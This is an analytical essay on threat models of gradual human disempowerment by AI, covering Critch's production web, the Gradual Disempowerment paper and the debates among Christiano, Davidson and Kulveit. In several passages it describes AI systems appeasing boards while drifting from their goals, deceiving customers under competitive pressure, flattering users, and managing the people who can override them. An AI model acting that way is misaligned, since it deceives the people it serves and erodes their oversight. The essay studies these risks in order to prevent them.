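Critch starts with several competing technology companies that sell "management assistant" software. The software analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it run their staff directly. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives. Firms that hold back from using it fall behind their competitors.

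Highly automated firms negotiate faster, and they begin to trade mostly with one another. These firms include companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, plus a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form the "production web", which can run without input from outside companies. One member develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers and given them generous payoffs.

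Humans lose oversight of the companies in stages. After the managers and staff have gone, the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves government auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts can't help either, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

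Critch's production web is more concrete than Part I of Christiano's story because Critch names sectors and explains how each check fails. He doesn't say how large an advantage the automated firms have.

### Changing who does what

Critch then retells the story three more times with different details, and everyone dies in all four versions. In the second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. The fourth version takes little more than a year. Automated trading organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150 and win people over with free houses.

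They all involve what Critch calls a "robust agent-agnostic process". "Robust" means the process tends to continue when someone interrupts it, and "agent-agnostic" means it matters little who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

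In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch compares it to a control loop, although unlike the loops in Robodebt it has no controller. Faster producers grow and slower ones disappear, whichever jobs they automate first. Fixing or closing one company might achieve little, because a competitor would take its place. Regulators who relied on a threat model built around that company would therefore focus on the wrong target. Critch still supports work on individual AI systems, but he also wants to reduce competitive pressure to a "tolerable level". He acknowledges that someone still has to work out what that level is in each industry.

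Four versions by one author can't show that an outcome is robust, because the author chose the ending each time. In the third version, banks and governments respond better, so Critch has to add competition between countries to reach the same ending. This suggests a weak point, since that version wouldn't reach its ending if the major economies agreed on common rules and enforced them. Readers can see this only because he describes what the countries do.

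Critch also tells a story in which two countries use AI to watch for attacks. In one variant the systems retaliate automatically, while in the other people decide, but they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A malfunction kills everyone in both variants. So a threat model that lists "human review" as a safeguard should also specify whether the reviewer is free to disagree.

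### Who is accountable

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort society-wide harms from AI by accountability. They ask whether one group is responsible for the technology, and whether that group expected a large effect, expected harm, intended harm, or was acting for a state.

| Type | Who is responsible | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single group | The production web |
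| 2. Bigger than expected | A group that expected little effect on society | Hate speech, generated to test a filter, leaks online |
| 3. Worse than expected | A group that expected a large effect but not serious harm | An email assistant learns to make its users anxious |
| 4. Willful indifference | A group that foresaw harm as a side effect | A company keeps growing by creating problems for its users |
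| 5. Criminal weaponization | Non-state actors who intend harm | Terrorism |
| 6. State weaponization | A state that intends harm | War |

Slow failures with no villain mostly belong to Type 1. Robodebt doesn't, since one government ran the scheme.

A Type 1 story can still be quite specific about who does what. In another of their stories, scientists release a free algorithm that predicts things about people from available data. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those applicants can't find work and turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and the arrests make its predictions about similar people even worse. No single party is responsible for the cycle, but the story has two kinds of deployer, and it's clear what each decides to do. A city could forbid its police to use the algorithm.

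For the production web, Critch and Russell recommend that governments regulate algorithms much as they regulate food and drugs. They also want an institution that monitors the automated economy and checks whether people could still shut it down or redirect it. Companies might have to report how they use computing power, as they already do for money. Regulators could act on these proposals, but they would still need to know what to look for in the reports.

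### Christiano's objection

Christiano replied in the comments on Critch's post that competition explains why firms produce a lot, but not why their owners stop benefiting. A firm run by well-aligned AI could automate everything, trade with the production web and still pay its shareholders. He asked why an AI chief executive that cared about the board's wishes wouldn't tell the board where things were heading.

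Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to stop checking in, because meetings made the company slow. Every board would want the others to slow down too, but the boards would fail to reach a deal. Christiano thought that an AI that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard case of misalignment. On that view, better alignment would prevent the disaster, and explaining it requires no separate theory of competition. Critch thought additional researchers would do more good by working on how companies and countries could reach deals to slow down.

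They also disagreed about the size of the effect. Christiano expected the cost of looking after people to be very small relative to the output of a fast-growing economy. He estimated that if the world saved 99 per cent of its income and one person saved only 95 per cent, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is nearer a third, which helps his case.) Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but he worried that in the early years many small advantages could add up without any one being large enough to alarm a regulator.

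Carl Shulman, who had also criticised Christiano's story, expected governments to force a slowdown if honest AI advisers warned their leaders that everyone was about to die, since a handful of states hold most of the world's economic and military power. Critch saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century.

The argument stalled when Christiano asked for an example. Critch believed that the production-minded parts of rival societies would cooperate better with each other than the societies themselves could. Christiano asked how American and Chinese widget makers would do this, since a firm that gave away its methods would lose out to firms that sold theirs. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but he didn't explain why that would leave their owners worse off. Christiano had also pointed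 out that the story describes few concrete decisions by individual AI systems, which made it hard to judge whether any particular one was misaligned. The argument needed a description of one decision and what each party stood to gain from it, which naming the widget makers would not have provided.

### Precise models without names

Economists have long explained collective disasters this way. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors who each put in €1,000. It keeps €30,000 in cash and lends out €70,000, and it could sell the loans quickly for only half their value. In a panic the bank can therefore raise €65,000, enough to repay 65 people. Anyone who expects 65 others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw before them, even if the bank was sound that morning. If the government insures deposits, depositors lose nothing by waiting, so they no longer have that reason to run.

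The standard account of overfishing has a similar form. Each boat owner keeps the value of an extra catch but bears only a small part of the damage to the stock, so the fleet grows until fishing barely pays. This doesn't happen if a single owner controls the fishery or someone enforces a limit on the total catch.

Both models specify the type of actor, what each actor gains or loses from each choice, and the condition under which the disaster does not occur. Neither names anyone, and adding names would not improve it. Critch specifies the type of actor and some of what each gains or loses, but only hints at the condition under which the disaster does not occur.

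*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) supplies all three in a model of identical firms that each decide what fraction of their workers to replace with AI. The workers are also customers, so every layoff reduces spending on what the firms sell.

Suppose a worker costs €100 per task and AI costs €30, so automating a task saves €70. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost wages from new jobs or benefits, and they spend half their income in this sector. Each automated task therefore removes €35 of demand. With ten firms, the firm that automates loses only €3.50 of that, and its competitors lose the rest. The automating firm also pays integration costs, which rise with each further task. If those costs keep the firms from automating everything, each automates nearly twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profits.

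This happens even when every firm foresees it, because automating is profitable whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that voluntary agreements and a universal basic income leave the incentive in place. A tax equal to the harm each firm passes on to the others, €31.50 per task here, would remove it. The problem also disappears if there is only one firm, since it would bear the whole €35 of harm. No firm automates if AI saves less than €3.50 a task.

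The model concerns the loss of customers, not the loss of oversight, so it doesn't show that the production web would form. But it shows that a scenario can be precise enough to test without naming firms. For example, it predicts that the more competitors a sector has, the further it will automate past the point that is good for it.

### How strong is the competition?

An equally simple model can represent the competition in Critch's story. In this model, some firms in a market let AI make decisions without human review, and the others have people check its decisions. The firms without review start with 10 per cent of sales and grow by 5 per cent a quarter, while those with review grow by 3 per cent.

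At the start, the unreviewed firms sell one-ninth as much as the reviewed firms. Each quarter multiplies that ratio by 1.05/1.03, or about 1.019. They have half the market when the ratio reaches 1, so it has to grow ninefold. In general, the number of quarters is

t = ln[(1 − s)/s] / ln[(1 + g)/(1 + h)]

where s is the starting share of the unreviewed firms, g is their growth rate and h is the growth rate of the reviewed firms. Here t is ln 9 / ln(1.05/1.03), which is about 114 quarters, or 29 years. If the unreviewed firms grow by 13 per cent instead, they need only 24 quarters, or 6 years.

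In 29 years, a society can hold several elections, run a public inquiry and change the law. Six years is only slightly longer than the Australian government took to act on its lawyers' warning about Robodebt. The table compares several actions a regulator might take.

| Situation | Growth per quarter, without and with review | Starting share | Time to half the market | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
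| Small advantage | 5% and 3% | 10% | 29 years | 14% |
| Small advantage, and review becomes cheaper | 5% and 4% | 10% | 57 years | 12% |
| Large advantage | 13% and 3% | 10% | 6 years | 41% |
| Large advantage, and the regulator closes half the unreviewed business | 13% and 3% | 5% | 8 years | 25% |
| Large advantage, and a levy slows the unreviewed firms | 8% and 3% | 10% | 12 years | 22% |

In the fourth row, the regulator knows exactly which firms to close, and all their customers move to firms with human review. Closing the firms gains only two years, and it would gain nothing if the customers moved to other firms without human review. The levy in the last row gains almost six years and doesn't require the regulator to single out a firm.

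The regulator could also remove the advantage completely by requiring human review at every firm, provided firms can't escape the rule by moving abroad. Or it could make firms pay for the damage their unreviewed decisions cause. The large advantage disappears if accidents, fines and lost customers shrink the unreviewed firms' sales by about 9 per cent a quarter, and the small one disappears at 2 per cent.

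Naming an actor matters more when one firm is hard to replace. If every company in the production web rented its management assistant from the same supplier, regulators could act on that supplier. Critch's story has several competing suppliers, so closing one would have little effect.

The model assumes constant growth rates, which don't last for decades, and ignores that some customers may prefer firms that check their work. It also leaves out that reviewed firms might copy their rivals and drop review, which would make the change faster than the formula predicts. Reaching half of one market would also fall far short of ending human control over an economy.

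### What recent work measures

Choosing between 29 years and 6 requires an estimate of the advantage, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise asks how strong the selection pressure is. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives partial answers.

Some evidence suggests that AI had given most firms little advantage by early 2026. Development Corporate summarises a working paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), based on a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries that ended in January 2026. According to the summary, 89 per cent saw no effect of AI on sales per employee over three years, and the average gain over the whole period was 0.29 per cent. More capable systems have appeared since then, so these figures are already old. By contrast, a briefing paper from CITP, a British trade policy centre, finds that firms with AI-skilled workers have about 18.6 per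 cent more sales.

How much the second figure matters depends on whether the gain repeats. If dropping human review raised sales by 18.6 per cent once, the unreviewed firms in the model would go from 10 per cent of the market to 11.6 per cent and stay there. They would take over only if they grew faster than the other firms quarter after quarter. Neither figure isolates the effect of human review, because a firm can hire AI specialists and still check everything the AI does.

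*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measures something closer to the harm that competition might select for. In simulated markets, optimising language models to win customers raised sales by 6.3 per cent, but the gain came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. Deception rose even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The results show a possible direction of selection, but simulated audiences can't sue a firm that has cheated them or stop buying from it.

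Better AI may also make human review more expensive. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on paying people to check AI that is nearly always right. Suppose checking an answer takes €1 worth of a worker's effort and catches every error, and the worker gets a bonus for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least €10. At one error in a thousand, it has to be at least €1,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that this cost grows without limit as AI accuracy improves, as long as pay depends only on accuracy.

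That would give Critch's process a cause that grows stronger over time. It also suggests that firms could counter the process by paying workers for something other than accuracy, such as finding deliberately planted errors.

Other work describes the pressure without measuring it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant expects competition to push firms to release models even when they know that serious harm is likely. Nearly all the people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describe human approval of AI decisions as the current default, and many expect it to loosen into general supervision. The exception is a defence project where national law prevents this change, however good the technology becomes, by requiring a human to take responsibility for lethal decisions.

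Competition can also benefit people. In the formal model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), AIs that need human cooperation bid against each other for it, which raises people's share of the output. The benefit disappears once the AIs no longer depend on people, however many AIs are competing. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), profits move towards checking and accountability as AI makes the work cheap, which could make human review an asset for some firms. Critch's pressure may therefore exist in some industries but not others.

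### What can replace a name

An author who can't name an actor can still describe a class of actors and a mechanism that favours some of them over others, estimate how strongly it favours them, and state what would stop it. The production web includes only the class of actors and the mechanism.

| | Bank run | Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Production web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of actors | Depositors in one bank | Competing firms in one sector | Automated firms in several sectors |
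| Mechanism | People who withdraw late may get nothing | Each firm keeps the savings and passes on most of the lost demand | Faster firms win business from slower ones |
| Strength | Set by the bank's cash and the resale value of its loans | Set by the savings, the lost demand and the number of firms | Not given |
| Condition that stops it | Deposit insurance | A tax on automation, or a single firm | A "tolerable level" of competition, not defined |

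Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* offers three general candidates for the last row: a world government, strong coordination among states, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. The third might work because a group that is safe from attack does not need to grow as fast. All three are hard to bring about, but a reader can at least check whether they hold. Critch's third version, for example, assumes that coordination among states has failed.

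Researchers could start measuring now how much competition rewards firms for dropping human approval, which the threat model leaves unspecified. They could take firms that have stopped requiring approval for a particular decision, such as setting prices or ordering stock, and compare their growth over the next two years with that of similar firms that kept it. Firms that drop approval may already be growing faster for other reasons, so a law that required only some firms to keep it would allow a cleaner comparison. A lasting difference of 2 percentage points a quarter would leave time for ordinary politics, but with a difference of 10 points, regulators would have to prepare before the harm was visible.

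## "Gradual Disempowerment" and the demand for detail

Competition drives Critch's production web. It also plays a large part in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), but that paper starts with the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people because they have always needed people. AI could end that need, and they might then drift away from what people want without any AI system trying to seize power. A version of the paper appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

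### Why institutions have served people

People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because they are useful, since an institution that depends on people's work has to keep them alive and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

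Most people influence what the economy produces by spending their wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and payments for labour about 60 per cent. Companies grow and sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because they can do useful work. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose both their wages and their influence over production. As in the production web, firms that keep close human oversight lose business. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which speeds up the replacement.

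Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that needs educated workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live mainly off income such as oil revenue, show what can happen when that need is weaker. They collect little tax, so citizens take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. AI profits could put many more governments in that position. Automated police and troops would also replace humans who might refuse an order, and better surveillance could let a state stop a protest before it grew.

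"Gradual Disempowerment" treats culture as ideas and customs that compete to spread. Every idea has so far needed human carriers, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas would remove that limit. The paper's example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data for later models, and people found they could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of text. Sydney is weak evidence for a culture that no longer needs people, because it did little harm and people did much of the spreading themselves, out of fascination.

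The outcome could be mild or severe. In what "Gradual Disempowerment" calls relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today while their share of influence shrinks. The paper compares this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

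### How trouble in one system reaches the others

An obvious reply is that the three systems can correct one another. If AI takes people's wages, the government can tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this shifts the burden onto the government while AI is making the government less dependent on its citizens.

An invented village of 100 residents shows how. Each resident earns €24,000 a year in wages, and ten of them also own the village's businesses and receive another €160,000 each. The council taxes all income at 30 per cent, and the other 90 residents supply 54 per cent of its revenue. Then AI replaces all the workers, and total income triples to €12 million, all of it going to the ten owners. The council raises the tax to 50 per cent and shares the proceeds equally, so everyone gets €60,000.

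The 90 residents are much better off than when they worked. But they supply none of the council's revenue, and they can no longer strike or withhold taxes. If the council stops paying them, they have no wages to fall back on. They can still vote, but their votes protect them only if the council continues to respect the results.

The paper gives similar reasons to doubt that other safeguards would work. A government that protects citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Companies can spend their profits to change laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

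These connections could also work in people's favour. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the three systems start out in fairly good shape, and he couldn't see from the paper why they wouldn't keep one another that way.

A toy model makes his question more exact. Suppose people have equal influence over the economy and the state, measured on a scale where 100 is full strength. Each year automation takes a fixed number of points from both. People's influence over each system also helps restore their influence over the other, adding 5 points a year at full strength, 2.5 at half strength, and so on.

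| Starting strength of both | Points lost each year | Points regained in the first year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 4 | 4.25 | Full strength after about 28 years |
| 75 | 4 | 3.75 | Half strength after about 37 years, none after about 57 |
| 100 | 6 | 5 | Half strength after about 26 years, none after about 37 |

In the first two rows, the same connection between the systems helps one society recover and drives the other into decline, with the dividing line at a starting level of 80. In the third row, automation takes away more than even healthy systems can restore, so a good start only delays the decline. Mutual reinforcement therefore can't be used to predict decline without estimates of the pressure from automation and the strength of the repairs. Kulveit and colleagues list the search for such tipping points among their research priorities but don't offer an estimate.

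### What the paper specifies

| Field | What *Gradual Disempowerment* gives |
|---|---|
| Deployer | Firms, governments and consumers in general |
| Decision domain | Many examples, such as investment, hiring, policing and drafting laws, but no case worked through |
| Asset | Human influence over the economy, culture and the state |
| Pathway | AI replaces people, institutions stop needing them, and their influence falls. No dates or thresholds |
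| Failed correction | Each system's power to correct the others, with reasons why it weakens |
| Observable sign | Several proposed measures, without a level that should cause alarm |
| Intervention point | Several proposed laws and taxes, which the authors expect to be temporary |

The fifth row is the paper's main advance on Christiano's story, which doesn't describe how a rescue in one institution could weaken another. The sixth is also an advance. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. They also suggest measuring the complexity of laws as a rough guide to whether people can understand them, but this would be hard to interpret because tax codes were too complex for most readers long before AI.

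Some familiar statistics, such as wages, would be misleading. In one possible future the paper sketches, drawing on economists' simulations, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation, so a few years of rising pay wouldn't count against the theory. A sceptic could fairly ask what evidence would, since the paper doesn't give a threshold for any measure.

"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation. It predicts that firms will look for ways around these rules, and will try harder the more profit they lose by complying. A country that adopted the rules alone might fall behind. The paper states that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

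### Who exactly would lose power?

Davidson's main complaint was that the paper isn't concrete enough about the fairly small number of people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies. He named Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI laboratories, and asked how each of them would end up powerless if their AI systems did what they wanted.

Davidson began with money. In the village, people as a group still receive every euro after automation, although ten of them control it. AI systems could take a share only if they earned and kept money of their own, or if they spent their owners' money in ways the owners wouldn't want. Competition doesn't obviously require owners to let AI systems keep money, because an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits. Davidson also thought AI systems might earn barely enough to rent the computers they run on,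 because companies can make new copies so quickly.

He expected culture and the state to depend on who held the wealth. Rich humans would remain the main audience for culture, so harmful ideas would lose out to ones that helped people flourish. Leaders would stay in charge of their governments. Like Shulman, he expected leaders to act on honest warnings from AI advisers, and he thought the number of people who had to agree would be small enough to make a deal possible.

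Davidson accepted that most citizens could lose their influence. He thought the more likely result was extreme concentration of power, in which a small elite keeps control and everyone else depends on it. He guessed that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI was about ten times less likely than either such a concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Once he had named these people, the argument shifted from vagueness to specific claims. In replies to his post, the paper's authors disputed whether owners keep their wealth, whether leaders keep real authority and whether rivals can make a deal.

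**Would owners keep their wealth?** Kulveit replied that owning shares in everything is harder than it sounds when the economy is changing radically. His co-author David Duvenaud gave a historical example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet they largely missed out on the new wealth. The example supports Davidson as much as Duvenaud, since the wealth went to other people. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. This point also supports Davidson as much as Kulveit, since, as another commenter answered, such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people and so favour the few humans who can invest.

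Kulveit's second point was that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Davidson said this was already true and asked why it would matter more in the future. The reply was that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. The 90 villagers are in the pensioner's position.

In a follow-up post, "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches", Kulveit says he has heard this kind of defence many times. When he asks how people will keep their economic power, they tell him the state will protect it, and when he asks about the state, they move the hard part of the problem somewhere else, like the pea in a shell game. People "flinch" when they turn to an easier question, for instance by leaving the problem to future AI systems. This is a useful warning against checking each system while assuming that the others are sound.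 But it doesn't answer Davidson, who had said he thought owners and leaders would have both the motive and the means to stop the process.

**Would leaders keep real authority?** Kulveit doubted that a few dozen people control large states and companies. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. British officials collect taxes and do much else in the King's name, but he has almost no say in it. A government's AI systems might likewise be loyal to the institution, and its leaders would then just approve what the systems proposed. If the systems were loyal to the president instead, the country would be moving towards personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expected citizens and the rest of the state to fight that.

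A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's side executed Charles I and later drove out James II, and after the French killed Louis XVI, other monarchs had good reason to give up power peacefully. On this reading, the history looks more like an AI takeover than a gradual loss of power. Another commenter thought kings also became dispensable, because nobles had once needed a royal court to settle their disputes and no longer did. That is closer to the paper's argument, but the two explanations are hard to separate in a single history.

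Davidson asked a more practical question. If officials saw the government's AI systems becoming loyal to the institution rather than to them, why wouldn't they change the systems' goals? Researchers could study this now by simulating a ministry in which the minister's instructions conflict with the department's rules. They could see whether the AI systems follow the minister or the rules, and whether they tell the minister about the conflict. A real government could decide in advance who may change its systems' instructions and who must approve the change.

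One of Kulveit's co-authors thought that leaders might knowingly give up power. A leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards and do as it pleased. The more people took such bargains, the harder it would be for others to compete without one. Rivals who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously right.

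Davidson asked why these leaders wouldn't hand over to an AI that represented their interests. The co-author answered that such an AI might exist but perform much worse than a less trustworthy one, so competition would stop people from using it. The size of that performance gap remains an open question, and it matters here much as the growth advantage of unreviewed firms does in the market-share model.

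Kulveit and Davidson also found that they had been using "aligned" differently. Kulveit meant roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants without gross mistakes. He thought gradual disempowerment could still happen with such AI. Given that definition, Davidson said he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. They still disagreed, but each now understood the other's claim.

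All this concerns elites, and Jedlička objects that the paper includes too little about everyone else. It assumes that AI-enhanced security forces could hold down a revolt, and it treats disempowerment as global. He expects organised conflict between people who live off the AI industry and people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than the textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. He also expects regions to diverge, since the European Union's social protections may soften the shock. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so his own example shows the limits of resistance. But anyone who predicts a worldwide loss of control needs to explain what would happen to a country where the resistance won.

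### Davidson's version

After criticising the scenario, Davidson tried to build the strongest version he could. It has about 20 frontier AI companies, with the United States, China, the European Union and the Middle East each developing their own systems. Hundreds of smaller firms adapt these systems for particular customers.

The AI systems in this version don't seek power, but they don't fully serve their users either. Companies that use them anyway gain a large advantage. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, such as that an AI is entitled to spend some resources on its own projects, or that what happens in 20 years doesn't matter. They prefer AI products that flatter them and play down the danger, so sellers supply those. Developers stop offering AI that is truthful about certain subjects because it makes them look bad. Governments tell themselves that they have to keep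 up with their rivals.

A minority sees what is happening and invests carefully, but its share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent systems that divert more than 99 per cent of what they produce to their own ends.

The leaders don't stop this, because there are now hundreds of them across companies and governments, and many deny that anything is being lost. They also can't check one another's promises. One country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of another country's AI to confirm that it will keep an agreement. The other country refuses the inspection because it fears the inspector will pass on its secrets.

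| What the story has to assume | Why it needs this | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems serve themselves but never seek power | If they sought power this would be an ordinary takeover, and if they were faithful their owners would keep control | Systems that turn out clearly one or the other |
| Alignment stays difficult or costly, even with millions of AI systems working on it | Otherwise people would fix the problem partway through | A cheap method that also works on more capable systems |
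| Many companies and states matter | A handful of leaders could make a deal | A few firms holding most of the market |
| People come to accept their losses | Otherwise voters and customers would object | Steady demand for AI that gives unwelcome warnings |
| Rivals can't verify each other's AI | Otherwise they could make binding agreements | Inspections that protect secrets |

Davidson himself doubted the first two assumptions. As Shulman had said of Christiano's story, people with fairly well-aligned AI might use it to align other systems. Badly aligned AI might sabotage that work, so a middle ground between the two may not last. Davidson also noted that beliefs often change because older generations die, but people in this future may live much longer. He found it hard to believe that people would let the process kill them all. A wasted future, in which most of the universe's resources go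 to things humans don't value, seemed more plausible to him.

He also considered a version in which researchers have solved alignment but companies choose not to sell truthful AI, and even their own staff come to believe flattering AI. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not one of the larger risks. He thought companies would have strong reasons to keep truthful systems for internal use.

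The added detail makes the story less probable, but it gives researchers specific things to track, such as whether AI products answer honestly when users ask about harm caused by the products' developers. Legislators could also act on it by requiring companies to keep a truthful version of their products available.

### Chin's chart

Chin made the scenario more specific in a different way, with a flowchart that runs from capable AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford to live. The flowchart follows a standard format for analysing risks: a hazard (the AI's general capabilities), an event (the displacement of labour) and a consequence (lost autonomy). It draws only on the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

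The chart helps decide where to act. For a sudden loss of control, Chin relies mostly on halting development before a model becomes too dangerous. That is much harder here because the hazard is a general capability that people want, so protection has to come later, through managing how organisations adopt AI and making sure people's needs are met. This points to employers, welfare ministries and labour regulators more than to AI developers, and suggests tracking displacement and household income.

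But the chart leaves out culture and the state, so it omits the reason Kulveit and colleagues expect correction to fail. Chin classifies the risk as non-linear and involving many agents, yet the chart's steps run in one direction, from capability to poverty. No step shows a government becoming less responsive as its citizens lose their jobs.

A reader with only the chart would probably recommend a basic income. In the village, that would prevent the last step, since everyone would have €60,000 a year. But it would leave 90 people dependent on a council that no longer needed them, which is the shifted burden the original paper warns about. The chart also misses relative disempowerment, because a society that grew richer while losing its influence would never reach the final box.

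Adding an arrow from job losses to tax revenue, and another from tax revenue to the government's need for its citizens, would restore part of the argument and suggest another intervention. Davidson proposed that the state give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so that they wouldn't depend on a government payment each year. They would still need the state to protect their property, but taking away what people already own is usually harder than cutting a benefit.

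### One threat model or several?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests avoiding the term in *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment*. Some people use it for any scenario where humans slowly lose power, while many readers will think of the paper's specific argument. He worries that people who believe different things will seem to agree, which would make support for each idea look broader than it is. For the general sense, he recommends "disempowerment which is gradual". One reply was that the new phrase wouldn't help much, because readers would translate it back and still disagree about what counts as gradual.

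Others fear that the term will attract people who mainly want to discuss AI's present-day harms, or who find talk of an AI takeover embarrassing. "Gradual Disempowerment" answers that a particular process needs a name, and that a broad label such as "understanding power" describes a field of study rather than a process.

Work from 2026 supports Greenblatt's concern. Several papers build on Kulveit and colleagues or reach a similar end state, but they describe different causes.

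*The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a case without any competition, in which people can override the plans of a single AI. Their power to do so is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, so managing these people can be a rational strategy, and they end up with formal authority but little control in practice. A treaty to slow competition would not address this.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment lies inside public institutions, which treat human judgement as a bottleneck and remove it to save money. Citizens keep their votes but can no longer effectively contest decisions. Robodebt began in much this way, although the courts could still end it. Calling this the primary mechanism is a strong claim, given how many others have been proposed.

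The most exact version is also the smallest. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI, and defines an index of how much power that person has lost:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone at the start − what they can now expect to achieve with the adviser

The model measures both amounts by the person's original goals. Suppose an investor could have made €100 alone and expects €120 with good advice. The index is −20, so the adviser has helped. But as the adviser's influence grows, the amount the investor could secure while ignoring it may fall from €100 to €60. If the advice then gets worse and the investor expects only €80, the index rises to 20 (€100 minus €80), yet refusing the advice would leave the investor with only €60. Someone could look better off for years while their fallback shrank. The model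 leaves for later work the possibility that the adviser changes what the person wants, which is a large part of the cultural risk that the original paper describes.

| Version | Who loses influence | Cause | Would less competition stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Humanity | Institutions stop needing people | Only in part |
| Davidson's reconstruction | Humanity, including elites | Rivals rely on AI that serves itself | Probably |
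| *The Veto Variable* | People who can override an AI | The AI manages them to avoid the override | No |
| *Policy myopia* | Citizens | Institutions remove human judgement to save money | Perhaps not |
| *Individual Disempowerment* | One person | Relying on advice weakens the fallback | No |

Someone who wants to prevent gradual disempowerment therefore first has to choose a row to address, because a remedy for one may not affect the others. The rows could also be connected. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which measures disempowerment in chatbot conversations, suggests that many distorted individual decisions could add up to gradual disempowerment if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone.

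Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, two of the paper's authors, don't claim that the work is complete. Duvenaud has called the field "much less shovel-ready" than work on AI systems that turn against their makers. Douglas has proposed projects that he thinks a capable undergraduate could usefully advance in 10 to 20 hours. They include finding indicators that policymakers could build rules around, working out what would make property rights fail, and simulating hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them. He also wants people to study causes other than competition, since a technology, like some drugs, can lead people to harm themselves even when nobody gains an advantage from it.

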